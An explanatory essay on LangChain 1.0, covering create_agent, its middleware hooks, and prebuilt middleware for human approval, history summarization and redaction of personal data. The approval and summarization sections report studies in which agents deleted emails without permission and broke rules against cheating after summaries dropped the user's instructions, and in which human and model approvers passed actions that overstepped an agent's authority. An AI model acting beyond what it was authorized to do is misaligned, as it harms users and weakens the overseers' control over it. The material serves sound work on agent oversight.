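# Harrison Chase on LangChain 1.0, create_agent and agent middleware

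## Why LangChain was rewritten for version 1.0

LangChain is an open-source framework, in Python and JavaScript, for building software agents that use language models. Harrison Chase wrote the first version in 2022, later co-founded the company of the same name, and is still its chief executive. In October 2025 the company released version 1.0, rebuilt around a single function, create_agent, and a system of add-on components called middleware.

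Chase (2025) gives the fullest account of the reasons in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, an essay published on 20 October 2025. He concedes that the original package was quick to start with but hard to adapt, and he presents 1.0 as the fix.

### Agents, tool calls and context

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot check today's weather or send an email. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and using tools until it gives a final answer. A tool is usually an ordinary function that a developer has written, such as get_weather, which takes a city's name and returns a forecast.

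When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the program sends the model the question and a description of get_weather. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, in this case get_weather with "San Francisco". The program then runs the function, adds the forecast to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, and that reply is the answer. LangChain (2025) described the same steps in its September post on the test version of 1.0, and noted that the package had contained some form of this loop since November 2022.

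Context is everything the model receives in one call: instructions, messages, tool descriptions and tool results. Context engineering is deciding what goes into it at each step. Chase took up the term early, though he did not coin it. Willison (2025) wrote in June that it had recently begun to gain traction, and quoted posts in its favour by Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Chase (2025) explains in *The rise of "context engineering"* that someone writing a prompt can polish one fixed text, whereas an agent's context keeps changing as the user types, tools return data and the history grows. So the developer has to write code that assembles it. That code might summarize a long conversation, fetch a preference the user stated last month, or turn a page of raw error data into one readable line.

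Chase also suggests that when an agent fails, developers ask whether the model could plausibly have done the task with what it received. If not, they should fix the context. If so, the model was not good enough and they should try a different one. He thinks bad context is the more common cause, increasingly so as models improve. He gives no figures for this, and his company sells LangSmith, a product for inspecting what went into each model call, so I would treat the claim as a practitioner's judgement. The case for rewriting LangChain requires only the weaker claim that developers must be able to see and change what the model receives.

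### From 800 lines to LangGraph

In the autumn of 2022 Chase was an engineer at the firm Robust Intelligence, as Goldman (2025), in *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn*, reported. LangChain was a side project of roughly 800 lines. Chase had been going to meetups, noticed that people experimenting with language models kept building the same few things, and put those patterns into a package. By his account ChatGPT came out a month later and interest took off. (Goldman has LangChain following ChatGPT by some weeks. The company's own later histories agree with Chase.)

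The typical product at the time was a chain, a fixed sequence of steps such as taking a question, searching the web, summarizing the results and returning an answer. The developer sets the order of these steps beforehand, whereas in an agent the model picks the next step. Chase kept adding connections to model providers and databases, and templates that let a beginner query a collection of documents in about five lines of code. He and Ankush Gola founded the company in February 2023.

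By that summer developers were complaining. Some of the complaints Chase lists were about maintenance: updates broke existing code, the package was bloated and conflicted with other software, and the documentation was out of date. The library also hid prompts, so developers could not easily see part of the model's input. Fixing one of these problems could worsen another. For example, when LangChain released version 0.1.0, it admitted that the package had become "bloated and unstable" because the team had tried to maintain everything to break less of its users' code.

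The complaint about control was harder to answer. A five-line template works because somebody else has already chosen the prompt, the order of the steps and how results go back to the model. That suits a demonstration, but a company preparing a product for customers will eventually want to change one of those choices, and then the template gets in the way. This account of the complaints comes from LangChain itself and doesn't say how many people made each one, though a founder has little reason to invent them.

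Chase responded with LangGraph, which his team began that summer and launched in early 2024. Developers lay out an application as a graph in which each node is a step and the connections determine which steps can follow. LangGraph has no hidden prompts. It is also a runtime, the software that keeps an application running once people are using it. It saves the agent's progress so a run can continue after a server restart, sends output to the user as it arrives, and can pause while a person steps in.

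This control made LangGraph slower to learn, as Chase acknowledges, and developers kept using the older LangChain package, which by October 2025 had some 80 million downloads a month. The company now maintained both LangGraph and the older package, which was easier to use but less flexible.

### Three goals and three design choices

A few months before the release, Chase and his colleagues decided to rebuild LangChain from scratch. He says they wanted to make getting started with an agent as easy as possible, let developers customize more than before, and give the package a runtime fit for production. They made a design choice to meet each goal.

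To make LangChain easier to use, the team focused on the tool-calling loop and dropped most of the rest. The company had explained in September that its users' needs had split over two years. Some applications required a completely custom design, for which it recommended LangGraph. Nearly all the others had settled on the same tool-calling loop, so one function could replace many templates.

For customization, LangChain 1.0 introduced middleware, reusable components that add code to the agent loop at fixed points, such as just before a model call. Chase says middleware gives developers control over context engineering "exactly where they need it". The new agent is built on LangGraph, so it can save its progress and pause without the developer having to learn LangGraph first.

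Middleware is the most important of the three. Chase had criticized agent abstractions, the ready-made agent functions in most frameworks, in April and again in his June essay. In June he objected that they can, in places, prevent a developer from changing what goes into the model or which steps run beforehand. Because create_agent is itself an agent abstraction, without middleware it would be open to the same objection, and developers who ran into its limits would have to move to LangGraph.

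### What came out, and when

Version 1.0 came out on 20 October 2025. Chase's essay of that day says "released today", and LangChain's *Changelog* gives the same date for version 1.0.0 of both LangChain and LangGraph. The detailed announcement, *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones* (Runkle, 2025), is dated 22 October, probably because the company staggered its publicity. It was holding what it called a launch week, and in a post of 20 October LangChain (2025) told readers to expect detailed articles on each launch over that week and the next. The release coincided with a $125 million funding round that valued the company at $1.25 billion. By November 2026 the valuation had risen to $3 billion, according to *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* (Dina, 2026).

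Of these four posts, Chase signed only the essay of 20 October. The announcement of 22 October is by Sydney Runkle and LangChain's open-source team, and the funding post and the September post carry only the company's name. Chase presumably agreed with all of them, but the promise of fine-grained control "at every step an agent takes" is in the announcement and not in his essay.

The main item in the release was create_agent, which builds a working agent from a model, a list of tools, a system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and, optionally, middleware. The agent loop was less new than the company's description of the package as "completely rewritten" suggests. A very similar function, create_react_agent, had been part of LangGraph for a year, and companies already ran it in production. Middleware was the larger novelty. Runkle's team supplied a few ready-made pieces, including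 one that pauses the agent for human approval, one that condenses long histories and one that redacts personal data.

LangChain 1.0 also changed how an agent produces structured output, which is an answer in fixed fields, such as a temperature and a description of the sky. This used to take an extra model call after the agent's loop had finished. It now happens inside the loop, which saves time and money.

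Standard content blocks give model replies a common format across providers. Providers no longer return plain text. A reply may consist of several typed pieces, such as reasoning, citations and tool calls, and each provider formats them differently. Runkle points out that switching providers could therefore break a developer's user interface or stored conversations. LangChain supported only a limited set of providers at first and said in its release notes that others would follow gradually.

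The company moved most of what it removed into a separate package, langchain-classic. The package includes the old chains, the document retrievers and the parsers that repair malformed model output. Developers can keep existing applications running by installing it and updating their import lines. Chase committed the company to supporting it "for an extended period of time", but didn't name an end date.

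Chase acknowledges that the rewrite required "massive breaking changes", but the company promised no more until version 2.0. Under LangChain's *Release policy*, any feature deprecated during the 1.x series keeps working until 2.0 arrives, and 1.0 then gets at least another year of security patches and critical fixes. The company seems to have kept its word so far. The changelog runs to version 1.4.0, from September 2026, and lists no breaking changes to the core package and no 2.0.

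The promise does not cover Deep Agents, the company's ready-equipped agent package, which has not yet reached version 1.0. In July 2026 a new version removed the planning to-do list from the default agent, and developers who relied on the list had to add it back themselves.

LangGraph reached 1.0 on the same day, mostly as a pledge of stability. According to LangChain's *LangGraph 1.0 is now generally available*, the only notable change was the deprecation of the module that contained create_react_agent, because that function's successor was now in LangChain. LangGraph needed little change because it was created after the complaints of 2023, and companies such as Uber, LinkedIn and Klarna had been running it for more than a year.

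### Framework, runtime and harness

After the release, the company had three overlapping packages to explain. Five days later, Chase (2025) tried to clarify how they differed in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*.

Chase classes LangChain as a framework, along with CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. A framework offers abstractions that give developers a simplified picture of how an agent works and a standard way to build one, so they can move between projects without starting over. He repeats the common complaint that bad abstractions hide the inner workings and get in the way of advanced uses.

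LangGraph is a runtime that handles the underlying infrastructure, most importantly durable execution, which is the ability to resume a run after a failure. It is most similar to systems such as Temporal, which are not specific to language models.

Deep Agents is a harness, the system around a model that turns it into a working agent. It comes with default prompts, planning tools and filesystem access. Chase describes it as being like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but for general use. Deep Agents builds on LangChain, which runs on LangGraph.

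Chase admits that "the lines are blurry". He says LangGraph is probably both a runtime and a framework, and that he had only begun to see the word "harness" in use. Human approval is an example of the overlap. He lists support for it among a runtime's functions, but a developer using create_agent turns it on with LangChain middleware.

LangChain's term for create_agent has changed since Chase's post. The current documentation defines an agent as a model plus a harness and calls create_agent itself "a minimal, highly configurable harness". The division of labour between LangChain and LangGraph has changed less. When a user asked in November 2025 whether LangGraph would eventually replace LangChain, Chase answered in *I'm Harrison Chase. Ask me anything on Nov 13 & 14th* that the two have distinct purposes and that LangChain is "all about that core, tool calling agent loop".

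Runkle (2026), in *Deep Agents vs LangChain vs LangGraph*, describes a system that does not fit the create_agent loop. It reads rental applications for a landlord, scores them, and then approves each one, rejects it, or passes it to a person. Only the reading needs a language model and fixed code does the rest, so the developer would write the system as a LangGraph graph and give the model no tools. Runkle recommends create_agent for a documentation assistant that may have to search several times before it can answer. She adds that Deep Agents is just the create_agent loop with a set of middleware already attached.

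## How create_agent and its middleware hooks work

Of the model, tools, system prompt and middleware that a developer can give create_agent, only the model is compulsory, according to LangChain's *create_agent*, the function's reference page. The code for a weather agent can be this short:

```python
weather_agent = create_agent(
    model="openai:gpt-5.4",
    tools=[get_weather],
    system_prompt="Answer questions about the weather.",
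    middleware=[A(), B()],
)
```

A and B stand for any two pieces of middleware. The tools can be plain Python functions. If the developer provides no tools, the agent calls the model without looping.

### The agent loop

The agent records each turn of the tool-calling loop in a message list. That list is the main part of the agent state, the data an agent carries from step to step. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the question becomes the first entry. The system prompt is not stored in the list, so the agent adds it to the front at every model call.

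The agent adds each tool's result to the message list as a tool message with the ID of the call it answers. The ID shows which result belongs to which call when one reply contains several, such as requests for the weather in two cities. When the model replies without a tool call, the agent returns the whole list, and the last message is the answer.

A run can also end when it reaches recursion_limit, a cap on the number of steps that developers can set in case the model keeps calling tools and never answers. Developers can also set return_direct on a tool to end the run after that tool, according to a reply to eric-burel's question on LangChain's forum, *Is create_agent formally producing a ReAct agent?* Middleware can end a run too.

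Moving structured output into the loop saves one model call per run. According to LangChain's notes on the first test version of 1.0, the earlier agent needed three model calls to answer a weather question with one tool call: one to request the forecast, one to answer in prose and one to fill in the fields of a weather report. An agent built with create_agent needs two, because the model fills in the report instead of answering in prose.

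Some providers have a built-in structured output feature, which create_agent can use. Otherwise, it gives the model an artificial tool whose arguments are the fields of the report, and the model answers by calling that tool. LangChain removed an older option, which asked for the format in a prompt, because it was not very reliable.

### From separate settings to hooks

Developers who wanted to change the earlier agent's loop had to use a collection of separate settings. *Agent Middleware* (2025), the September post that introduced the new design, describes how LangChain added these over about two years. LangChain first let developers pass in fixed information about the user and add their own fields to the agent state. Then it let them replace the prompt with a function that writes a new one for each call, and later do the same for the whole message list. It then added a step before the model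 call, a step after it, and finally a function that picks the model.

LangChain concedes that the agent ended up with many settings, many of which depended on one another, and that it was hard to combine several versions of one setting or offer ready-made ones. It gives no examples, but the migration guide contains likely ones. The earlier agent took a single function for the step before the model call, so a developer who wanted to shorten the history and also remove personal data had to write both into that function. The function that picked the model also picked its tools, so a developer who only wanted to hide a tool had to deal with model choice too.

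Middleware replaced most of these settings with hooks, which are fixed points in the loop where a developer can add code. Several pieces of middleware can use the same hook. The table is based on the migration guide.

| What the developer wants to change | Setting in the earlier agent | Replacement in create_agent |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt, from call to call | A function passed as prompt | wrap_model_call, or its shorthand dynamic_prompt |
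| What happens before a model call | pre_model_hook | before_model |
| What happens after a model call | post_model_hook | after_model |
| Which model to use | A function passed as model | wrap_model_call |
| What happens when a tool fails | handle_tool_errors | wrap_tool_call |
| Which extra fields the agent state has | state_schema | state_schema on the middleware (the old setting still works) |

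The September 2025 test version had only three hooks. Code in before_model and after_model could update the agent state or send the run to a different step. The third hook, modify_model_request, also ran before the model call, but its changes applied only to that call, not to the agent state. It could change the prompt, messages, tools, model and model settings. LangChain used it, for example, to add tags that let Anthropic's servers reuse their work on a repeated prompt.

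None of these hooks ran just once per run, and none could repeat a failed model call without going back through the loop. LangChain added before_agent, after_agent and a retry hook in the test version that LangChain (2026) dates to 6 October 2025. In the current design, wrap_model_call has replaced both the retry hook and modify_model_request.

### The six hooks

Today, before_agent runs once at the start of a run and after_agent runs once at the end. In *How Middleware Lets You Customize Your Agent Harness*, Runkle (2026) suggests using before_agent to load memory or check the initial input, and after_agent to save results and send notifications. One of LangChain's ready-made middleware components uses both hooks to start a command-line shell for the agent and shut it down afterwards.

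The before_model and after_model hooks run before and after every model call. A developer might use before_model to trim an overlong history. Because after_model runs after the model has replied but before any tool runs, Runkle considers it the natural place for human approval.

These four hooks run in sequence, each as a separate step in the LangGraph graph that create_agent builds. Each hook receives the agent state and can return changes to it before the next step runs.

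The other two hooks, wrap_model_call and wrap_tool_call, run around a call. The developer writes a function that receives a request and a handler, and the handler is what actually carries out the call. According to LangChain's *Custom middleware*, the developer's code can run the handler zero, one or several times:

- If it never runs the handler, no call takes place and the code has to supply a reply itself, such as a stored answer to a question the agent has met before.
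- If it runs the handler once, the call goes ahead as usual.
- If it runs the handler several times, it can retry a call that failed. LangChain's example tries the model up to three times and passes on the error only when the third attempt fails.

The code can also change the request before it runs the handler. In one example from LangChain's *Agents*, the code withholds the delete_data tool from the model if the user is an editor, and provides only tools whose names start with "read_" if the user is a viewer. Another example switches to a stronger model once a conversation has more than ten messages. These changes last for a single call, and the next request starts with the agent's usual model and tools.

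Developers can use wrap_tool_call in a similar way for tool calls. If a tool tries to divide by zero, for instance, the hook can catch the error and return a message telling the model to check its input and try again, so the run continues.

Some middleware needs both wrap hooks. Suppose a developer wants to offer the model a tip calculator that was not in the agent's original list of tools. Code in wrap_model_call can add the calculator to the request so the model can call it. But the agent has no function registered under that name, so code in wrap_tool_call has to supply one when the call arrives.

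Developers can write a single hook as a Python function with a one-line label, such as @before_model, above it. If they want several hooks to share settings, they put the hooks in a class. Either way, the hooks become part of the agent's graph. LangChain's *Overview* of middleware explains that the hooks stay with the agent when a developer places it inside a larger LangGraph application.

### Order, state and jumps

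An agent's middleware hooks run in an order set by the middleware list. Before hooks run in list order, and after hooks run in reverse. Wrap hooks nest, with the first piece of middleware on the outside and the model or tool in the middle. The first piece in the list is thus the first to handle a request and the last to handle the reply. LangChain took this arrangement from web servers, where middleware has long worked the same way.

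The order in which middleware is nested can change what it does. Suppose one piece of middleware retries failed model calls, another logs each call, and both use wrap_model_call. If the retry middleware comes first, it wraps the logger, so three attempts produce three log entries. If the logger comes first, it wraps all the attempts and writes one entry. The before_model hooks don't run again in either case, because the retry repeats only what it wraps.

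Sequential hooks change the agent state by returning the fields to update. LangGraph then combines the old and new values using a rule called a reducer. The reducer for messages adds to the list, so a hook that returns one message doesn't erase the conversation. An ordinary field takes the new value.

Middleware can also add its own fields. LangChain's example is a counter named model_call_count. Code in after_model adds one to it after each reply, and code in before_model ends the run if the count is greater than 10. This allows eleven model calls, since the count is still 10 when the eleventh is about to start.

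Wrap hooks must return the reply from the call they surround, so a hook around a model call attaches its state changes to that reply. If two nested hooks set the same ordinary field, the outer hook's value wins. If an outer hook retries the call, LangChain discards the state changes from earlier attempts.

A sequential hook can also redirect the run by returning a value for jump_to. A jump to "model" starts a new model call, beginning with any before_model hooks. A jump to "tools" goes to the step that runs tools, and a jump to "end" finishes the run, though any after_agent hooks still execute.

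In a September 2025 code change, LangChain gave an example of a jump back to the model. The example treats "pineapple" as an unsafe word. When a user asks about pineapples and the model's reply contains the word, code in after_model adds a message asking for a new reply about apples instead, then jumps back to the model. The model then replies about apples, but its first reply stays in the message list, so an application that displays the whole list would still show it.

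The same code change required developers to declare in advance which jumps a hook may make. They do this with a setting named can_jump_to, which creates the extra paths in the graph, as LangChain's *hook_config* explains. The setting is easy to forget. Judging by Supermodel Tools' *_add_middleware_edge()*, a copy of the source code that connects the hooks, a hook with no declared jumps can lead only to the next step. If it returns a jump anyway, the run continues as normal, so a hook meant to stop a run after too many model calls would never do so.

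### A weather agent with two pieces of middleware

In this example, the weather agent from the start of this section uses A and B, each with all six hooks. The user asks about San Francisco, the model calls get_weather once, the tool returns "Sunny, 72°F", and the model answers.

| Step | What runs, in order | Messages in the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | before_agent: A, then B | 1 |
| 2 | before_model: A, then B | 1 |
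| 3 | wrap_model_call: A around B around the model, which calls get_weather | 2 |
| 4 | after_model: B, then A | 2 |
| 5 | wrap_tool_call: A around B around get_weather | 3 |
| 6 | before_model: A, then B | 3 |
| 7 | wrap_model_call: A around B around the model, which answers | 4 |
| 8 | after_model: B, then A | 4 |
| 9 | after_agent: B, then A | 4 |

With two model calls and one tool call, before_agent, wrap_tool_call and after_agent run once for each piece of middleware, while before_model, wrap_model_call and after_model run twice. That makes nine hook runs per piece and eighteen across the two pieces. If the user had asked about two cities and the model had requested both forecasts in one reply, wrap_tool_call would have run twice for each piece and the other counts would not have changed.

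The website Supermodel Tools publishes copies of LangChain's own tests, which confirm parts of this. In *test_create_agent_invoke()*, a fake model with two pieces of middleware calls one tool and then answers. The test checks for the same sequence of four messages: the user's message, the tool call, the tool's result and the answer.

The fake model in Supermodel Tools' *test_agent_hooks_run_once_with_multiple_model_calls()* calls a tool on two successive turns before it answers. before_model and after_model run three times each, and before_agent and after_agent once. The test then sends a second message in the same conversation, and before_agent runs again. Developers can therefore expect before_agent to run once per user message, although a comment in the test describes it as running once per "thread", LangGraph's term for a conversation.

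### Ending a run at 50 messages

One of LangChain's examples of custom middleware limits the length of a conversation. Before each model call, its before_model hook counts the messages. If there are 50 or more, it adds the message "Conversation limit reached." and jumps to the end.

Suppose A is now this limit and the weather agent also has a checkpointer, which saves agent state. The message list then grows from one question to the next. Each question about one city adds four messages, so the list has 48 after twelve questions, and the thirteenth question makes 49. That is below the limit, so the model runs and calls get_weather. The tool call and the forecast bring the list to 51.

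The agent now has the forecast and needs only one more model call to answer. But A checks the list again before that call, finds 51 messages and ends the run. The user gets "Conversation limit reached." instead of the weather. This wastes one get_weather lookup. If the tool had sent an email, the user would have received no confirmation that it went out.

The jump also skips hooks in other middleware. In Supermodel Tools' *test_create_agent_jump()*, the second of two pieces of middleware jumps to the end from before_model. Both before_model hooks run, but the model call, the wrap hooks and the after_model hooks do not. In the weather agent, A comes first, so its jump also skips B's before_model hook. Any record B keeps of model calls will show one call for the thirteenth question, and after_agent is the only one of B's hooks that will run once the limit takes effect.

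The fourteenth question brings the list to 53 messages, and A ends that run before the model sees the question. The same will happen to every later question until something shortens the history or the user starts a new conversation. To avoid cutting off an answer halfway, the developer could have A check the limit only when the latest message comes from the user. The thirteenth question would then get its forecast, and A would first end a run at the fourteenth.

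## What the approval, summarization and redaction middleware do

Developers can use ready-made middleware instead of writing every hook themselves. LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware* lists 22 pieces, including the three for approval, summarization and redaction that came with version 1.0.

### One database deletion, step by step

The approval middleware is HumanInTheLoopMiddleware. A developer gives it a policy that names tools and the decisions a reviewer may make about each. In an example from LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the policy lets the agent read data freely but requires a reviewer's decision for writing files and running database commands. The reviewer may approve or reject a database command but not edit it.

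A user asks the agent to delete old records from the database. The run then goes like this:

1. The model replies with a tool call for execute_sql. Its query deletes every record more than 30 days old. The user never said what counts as old, so the 30 days are the model's choice.
2. The middleware's after_model hook checks the call against the policy. Because execute_sql requires a decision, the hook raises an interrupt, which pauses the run until someone supplies an answer.
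3. The checkpointer saves the agent state, and the application receives the query and the permitted decisions.
4. The application shows these to a reviewer, who approves.
5. The application calls the agent again with the decision and the conversation's thread ID. LangGraph loads the saved state, execute_sql runs, and the model receives the result and carries on.

The checkpointer is necessary because the original call to the agent has already ended by step 4, so the run can only resume from saved state. That can happen months later or on another machine, according to LangChain's *`interrupt`*. LangChain's example keeps the state in memory, which is enough for testing, but restarting the program would lose every pending request. LangChain tells developers to use a database in production.

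The policy can allow up to four decisions. If the agent had proposed an email instead, they would work as follows.

| Decision | What happens to the email | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| approve | The tool sends it as written | The tool's usual result |
| edit | The tool sends it with the reviewer's changes, such as a new recipient | The result, after a note that a reviewer replaced the call |
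| reject | The tool does not run | An error with the reviewer's reason, or a default message against retrying |
| respond | The tool does not run | The reviewer's text, marked as a successful result |

The last option, respond, is for tools that exist only to ask a person something, such as "Which colour do you want?" A reviewer who used it to refuse an email would tell the model that the tool had succeeded, and the model might then tell the user that the email had been sent. LangChain's own email example leaves respond out.

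### Where approval falls short

According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, a tool that the policy doesn't mention runs without review. If a developer gives the agent a drop_table tool and forgets to update the policy, the agent can delete tables unsupervised. A stricter design would pause for every unlisted tool, but it would cause many more interruptions.

Editing a tool call leaves the original call in the model's earlier message, so the result may not match that call. LangChain warns that after a large edit the model may re-evaluate its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected. The note in the table is meant to prevent this by telling the model not to issue the original call again.

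The reviewer also sees only the tool's name, its arguments and a description. In the deletion example, the reviewer would see the query but not how many records it would remove. The developer can supply a function that writes the description, and that function could count the records first.

Approval is also unavailable for one of the riskier tools. LangChain's middleware for the command-line shell does not yet work with interrupts.

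### Conditions and separate interrupts

In 2026 LangChain let developers attach a condition, called `when`, to a tool so that only some calls pause for approval. One documented condition pauses any database command that doesn't start with `SELECT`, so ordinary lookups go through and reviewers see fewer requests.

The condition runs again when the agent resumes, and it must return the same result both times. Suppose a developer wants deletions reviewed only outside office hours, which start at 9:00. The model proposes a deletion at 8:50 and the run pauses. The reviewer rejects it at 9:05, but by then the condition no longer requires a review, so LangChain ignores the rejection and the deletion runs. A condition that depends only on the call's arguments avoids this.

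The other addition concerns replies with several tool calls. By default, the middleware puts all the calls that need review into one interrupt, and the application answers with a list of decisions in the same order. In one example, a user asks the agent to archive old orders and then delete them, and the model requests both at once. A reviewer might approve the archiving and reject the deletion until the archive exists. If the application sent those decisions in the wrong order, it would approve the deletion and reject the archiving.

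In the new per-call mode, each call has its own interrupt and ID, and LangGraph checks that an answer is valid before saving it. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release. But if an application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their requests still appear to be pending. Answering those requests again runs the tools twice.

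Middleware order matters more in per-call mode because the pause happens inside the tool call. Developers should list the approval middleware before any middleware that retries failed tools, or the reviewer will have to approve each retry. When the agent resumes, anything listed before the approval middleware runs again up to the pause, so middleware there that writes to an audit log before each tool call would record a single deletion twice.

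### How carefully people review

Chase thinks agents currently work best when a person checks what they produce. In *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he says agents can do a lot of work but are not extremely reliable, so they are best used to produce "a first draft of something". A coding agent, for example, usually proposes a change for review instead of putting it straight into the live product.

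An email awaiting approval fits this description well, since the reviewer can read all of it. A database command is harder to judge because the reviewer has to work out its effects. Approval requests also arrive during the work, perhaps dozens of times, whereas a finished draft arrives once.

The published data on approval requests are discouraging, though they come from coding agents rather than LangChain's middleware. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests and warns that people stop paying close attention after a while. The percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval.

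Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) report in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that 64% of 203 developers who used coding agents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check requests less. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general, though people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness.

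*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan that had a similar result. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and people had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority. Salerno and colleagues also caution designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

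This is a reason for LangChain developers to request approval rarely and to give the reviewer something concrete to check. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without looking closely. This is only a correlation, and careful people may check both code changes and commands closely.

### Auto mode

LangChain's auto mode, a beta feature that requires version 1.5.0, uses a model instead of a person to approve tool calls. Before each call to a tool on the developer's list, this decision model estimates the probability that the call is risky or that the user did not authorize it. If the probability is 0.5 or higher, the middleware blocks the call and returns an error to the agent's model. As with human approval, tools that are not on the list run unchecked.

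LangChain's documentation gives no error rates for this, but Anthropic has published some for Claude Code's auto mode, which works on the same principle with a different model and its own rules. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement on running with no checks, but possibly a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems.

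A developer can combine the two approaches. LangChain does this in its coding agent, Deep Agents Code, which uses fixed rules and a decision model first and falls back on a person.

### What a summary leaves out

The summarization middleware condenses an agent's older messages once the history reaches a set size. In LangChain's main example, the threshold is 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. The middleware keeps the latest 20 messages unchanged, and a cheaper model summarizes the rest.

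Suppose a user starts a conversation with an email assistant by asking it not to delete anything without permission. The conversation reaches 4,000 tokens at its 33rd message.

| | Model receives before | Model receives after |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | In full | In full |
| Messages 1–13 | In full, including the user's instruction | One summary |
| Messages 14–33 | In full | In full |

The instruction now remains only if the summary includes it. If the developer had put it in the system prompt, summarization would not have removed it, because create_agent keeps that prompt outside the message list.

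These settings suit short messages. If messages average 200 tokens, the 20 that the middleware keeps add up to 4,000, so the history stays above the threshold however short the summary is. Another of LangChain's examples triggers summarization at six messages but keeps 20, so there is nothing to summarize until the conversation exceeds 20 messages.

A less obvious setting can lose far more because, by default, the middleware gives the summarizing model at most 4,000 tokens of old messages and trims the rest. That does no harm in the example above. But if a developer sets the threshold at 80,000 tokens and the latest 20 messages take up 10,000, the summarizing model sees at most 4,000 of the other 70,000 tokens, or about 6%. Developers can turn the trimming off, according to LangChain's *SummarizationMiddleware*. They can also change the instructions for the summary. In a copy of the source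 code published by Supermodel Tools, the default instructions include requests for, among other things, rejected options and any files the agent created or changed.

Several studies in 2026 measured what summaries lose, though none tested LangChain's middleware. For *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an inbox to review and told it not to act until instructed. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the history was summarized. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. In wider tests on long conversations, mostly of about 100,000 tokens, only 17% of such instructions survived on average. Summaries of short histories lost much less, and in one set of conversations about 90% of instructions survived at 10,000 tokens. LangChain's 4,000-token example may therefore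 be safer than these figures suggest, at least for the first summary.

More capable models have the same problem. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a task with three rules against cheating, one of which banned internet access. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Yet for the models with the largest context windows, task scores barely changed with how often the history was summarized, so a developer who tests only whether the agent finishes its work could miss the loss. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

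Summarization can also lose facts. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a model condensed 2,000 facts about drugs to about one thirty-seventh of their length and then answered questions on 20 of them. It got eight right and, instead of making up answers to the other twelve, replied that it no longer had the information. The test was small, and the compression was extreme.

Compaction is the general term for shortening an agent's context. Chase calls it "still very manual" because the author of the harness decides how to do it. He says Anthropic lets the model choose when to compact, but he hasn't seen many people use this. He also describes saving the full messages to a file so the agent can look things up later. When Salle and colleagues tried that, it did not improve task scores over an ordinary summary, and one model did worse.

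Wang and colleagues had more success when they stored the user's standing instructions separately and added them back after each summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. A LangChain developer could do something similar by keeping the instructions in a separate field of the agent state and adding them to each request with wrap_model_call.

### Redacting personal data

Each instance of PIIMiddleware searches messages for text that fits the pattern of one kind of data. The built-in detectors cover email addresses, credit card numbers, web addresses, IP addresses and MAC addresses (which identify network hardware). The card detector also applies a checksum that genuine card numbers satisfy, which rules out most other long numbers.

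The developer chooses what happens to a match:

- Redact, the default, replaces an email address with the placeholder [REDACTED_EMAIL].
- Mask hides part of the value and might leave the last four digits of a card number visible.
- Hash substitutes a code that is always the same for the same value, so an analyst can tell that two messages mention one customer without seeing who it is.
- Block raises an error.

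Redaction can interfere with the agent's task. If a user writes "Send the invoice to anna@example.com" and the middleware redacts the address, the model doesn't have the address it needs to send the invoice.

By default, the middleware checks only what the user writes. If the agent looks up a customer in a database, the customer's address reaches the model unless the developer has also turned on checking for tool results. Checking the model's replies is a separate setting, also off by default.

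The October 2025 announcement mentioned phone numbers and social security numbers, but neither has a built-in detector. The definitions in LangChain's JavaScript package list the same five types as the Python documentation. Developers have to write the missing detectors, and LangChain's documentation includes a sample for each. The sample phone pattern matches 555-123-4567 but misses (555) 123-4567, and it would also match an eight-digit order number. The social security sample requires hyphens, so it misses 123456789.

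Streaming, in which an application displays a reply while the model is still writing it, used to be a larger gap. The output check ran after the model had finished, when the user had already seen the text. In May 2026 a LangChain developer proposed checking text as it streamed, and version 1.3.2 added the feature. CodSpeed's *feat(langchain): redact streamed PII in flight on `PIIMiddleware`* lists several corrections from a single day. One removed a rule that released text at each space, presumably because a card number written in four groups could have been released one group at a time. Another closed a gap in the block option.

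With output checking on, the middleware now holds back the last 128 characters of a reply until more text arrives or that part of the reply ends. If "anna@exam" arrives first and then "ple.com", the middleware can join the two and redact the address before the user sees any of it. It treats streamed tool arguments and tool results the same way. It can still release the start of a match longer than 128 characters, such as a very long web address, before the rest arrives.

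## Does middleware give control without losing flexibility?

Six months before LangChain 1.0 came out, LangChain's chief executive accepted in *How to think about agent frameworks* (Chase, 2025) that ready-made agents, like those create_agent builds, make it easier to get started. But he did not think they were good enough to build reliable agents "yet (and maybe ever)".

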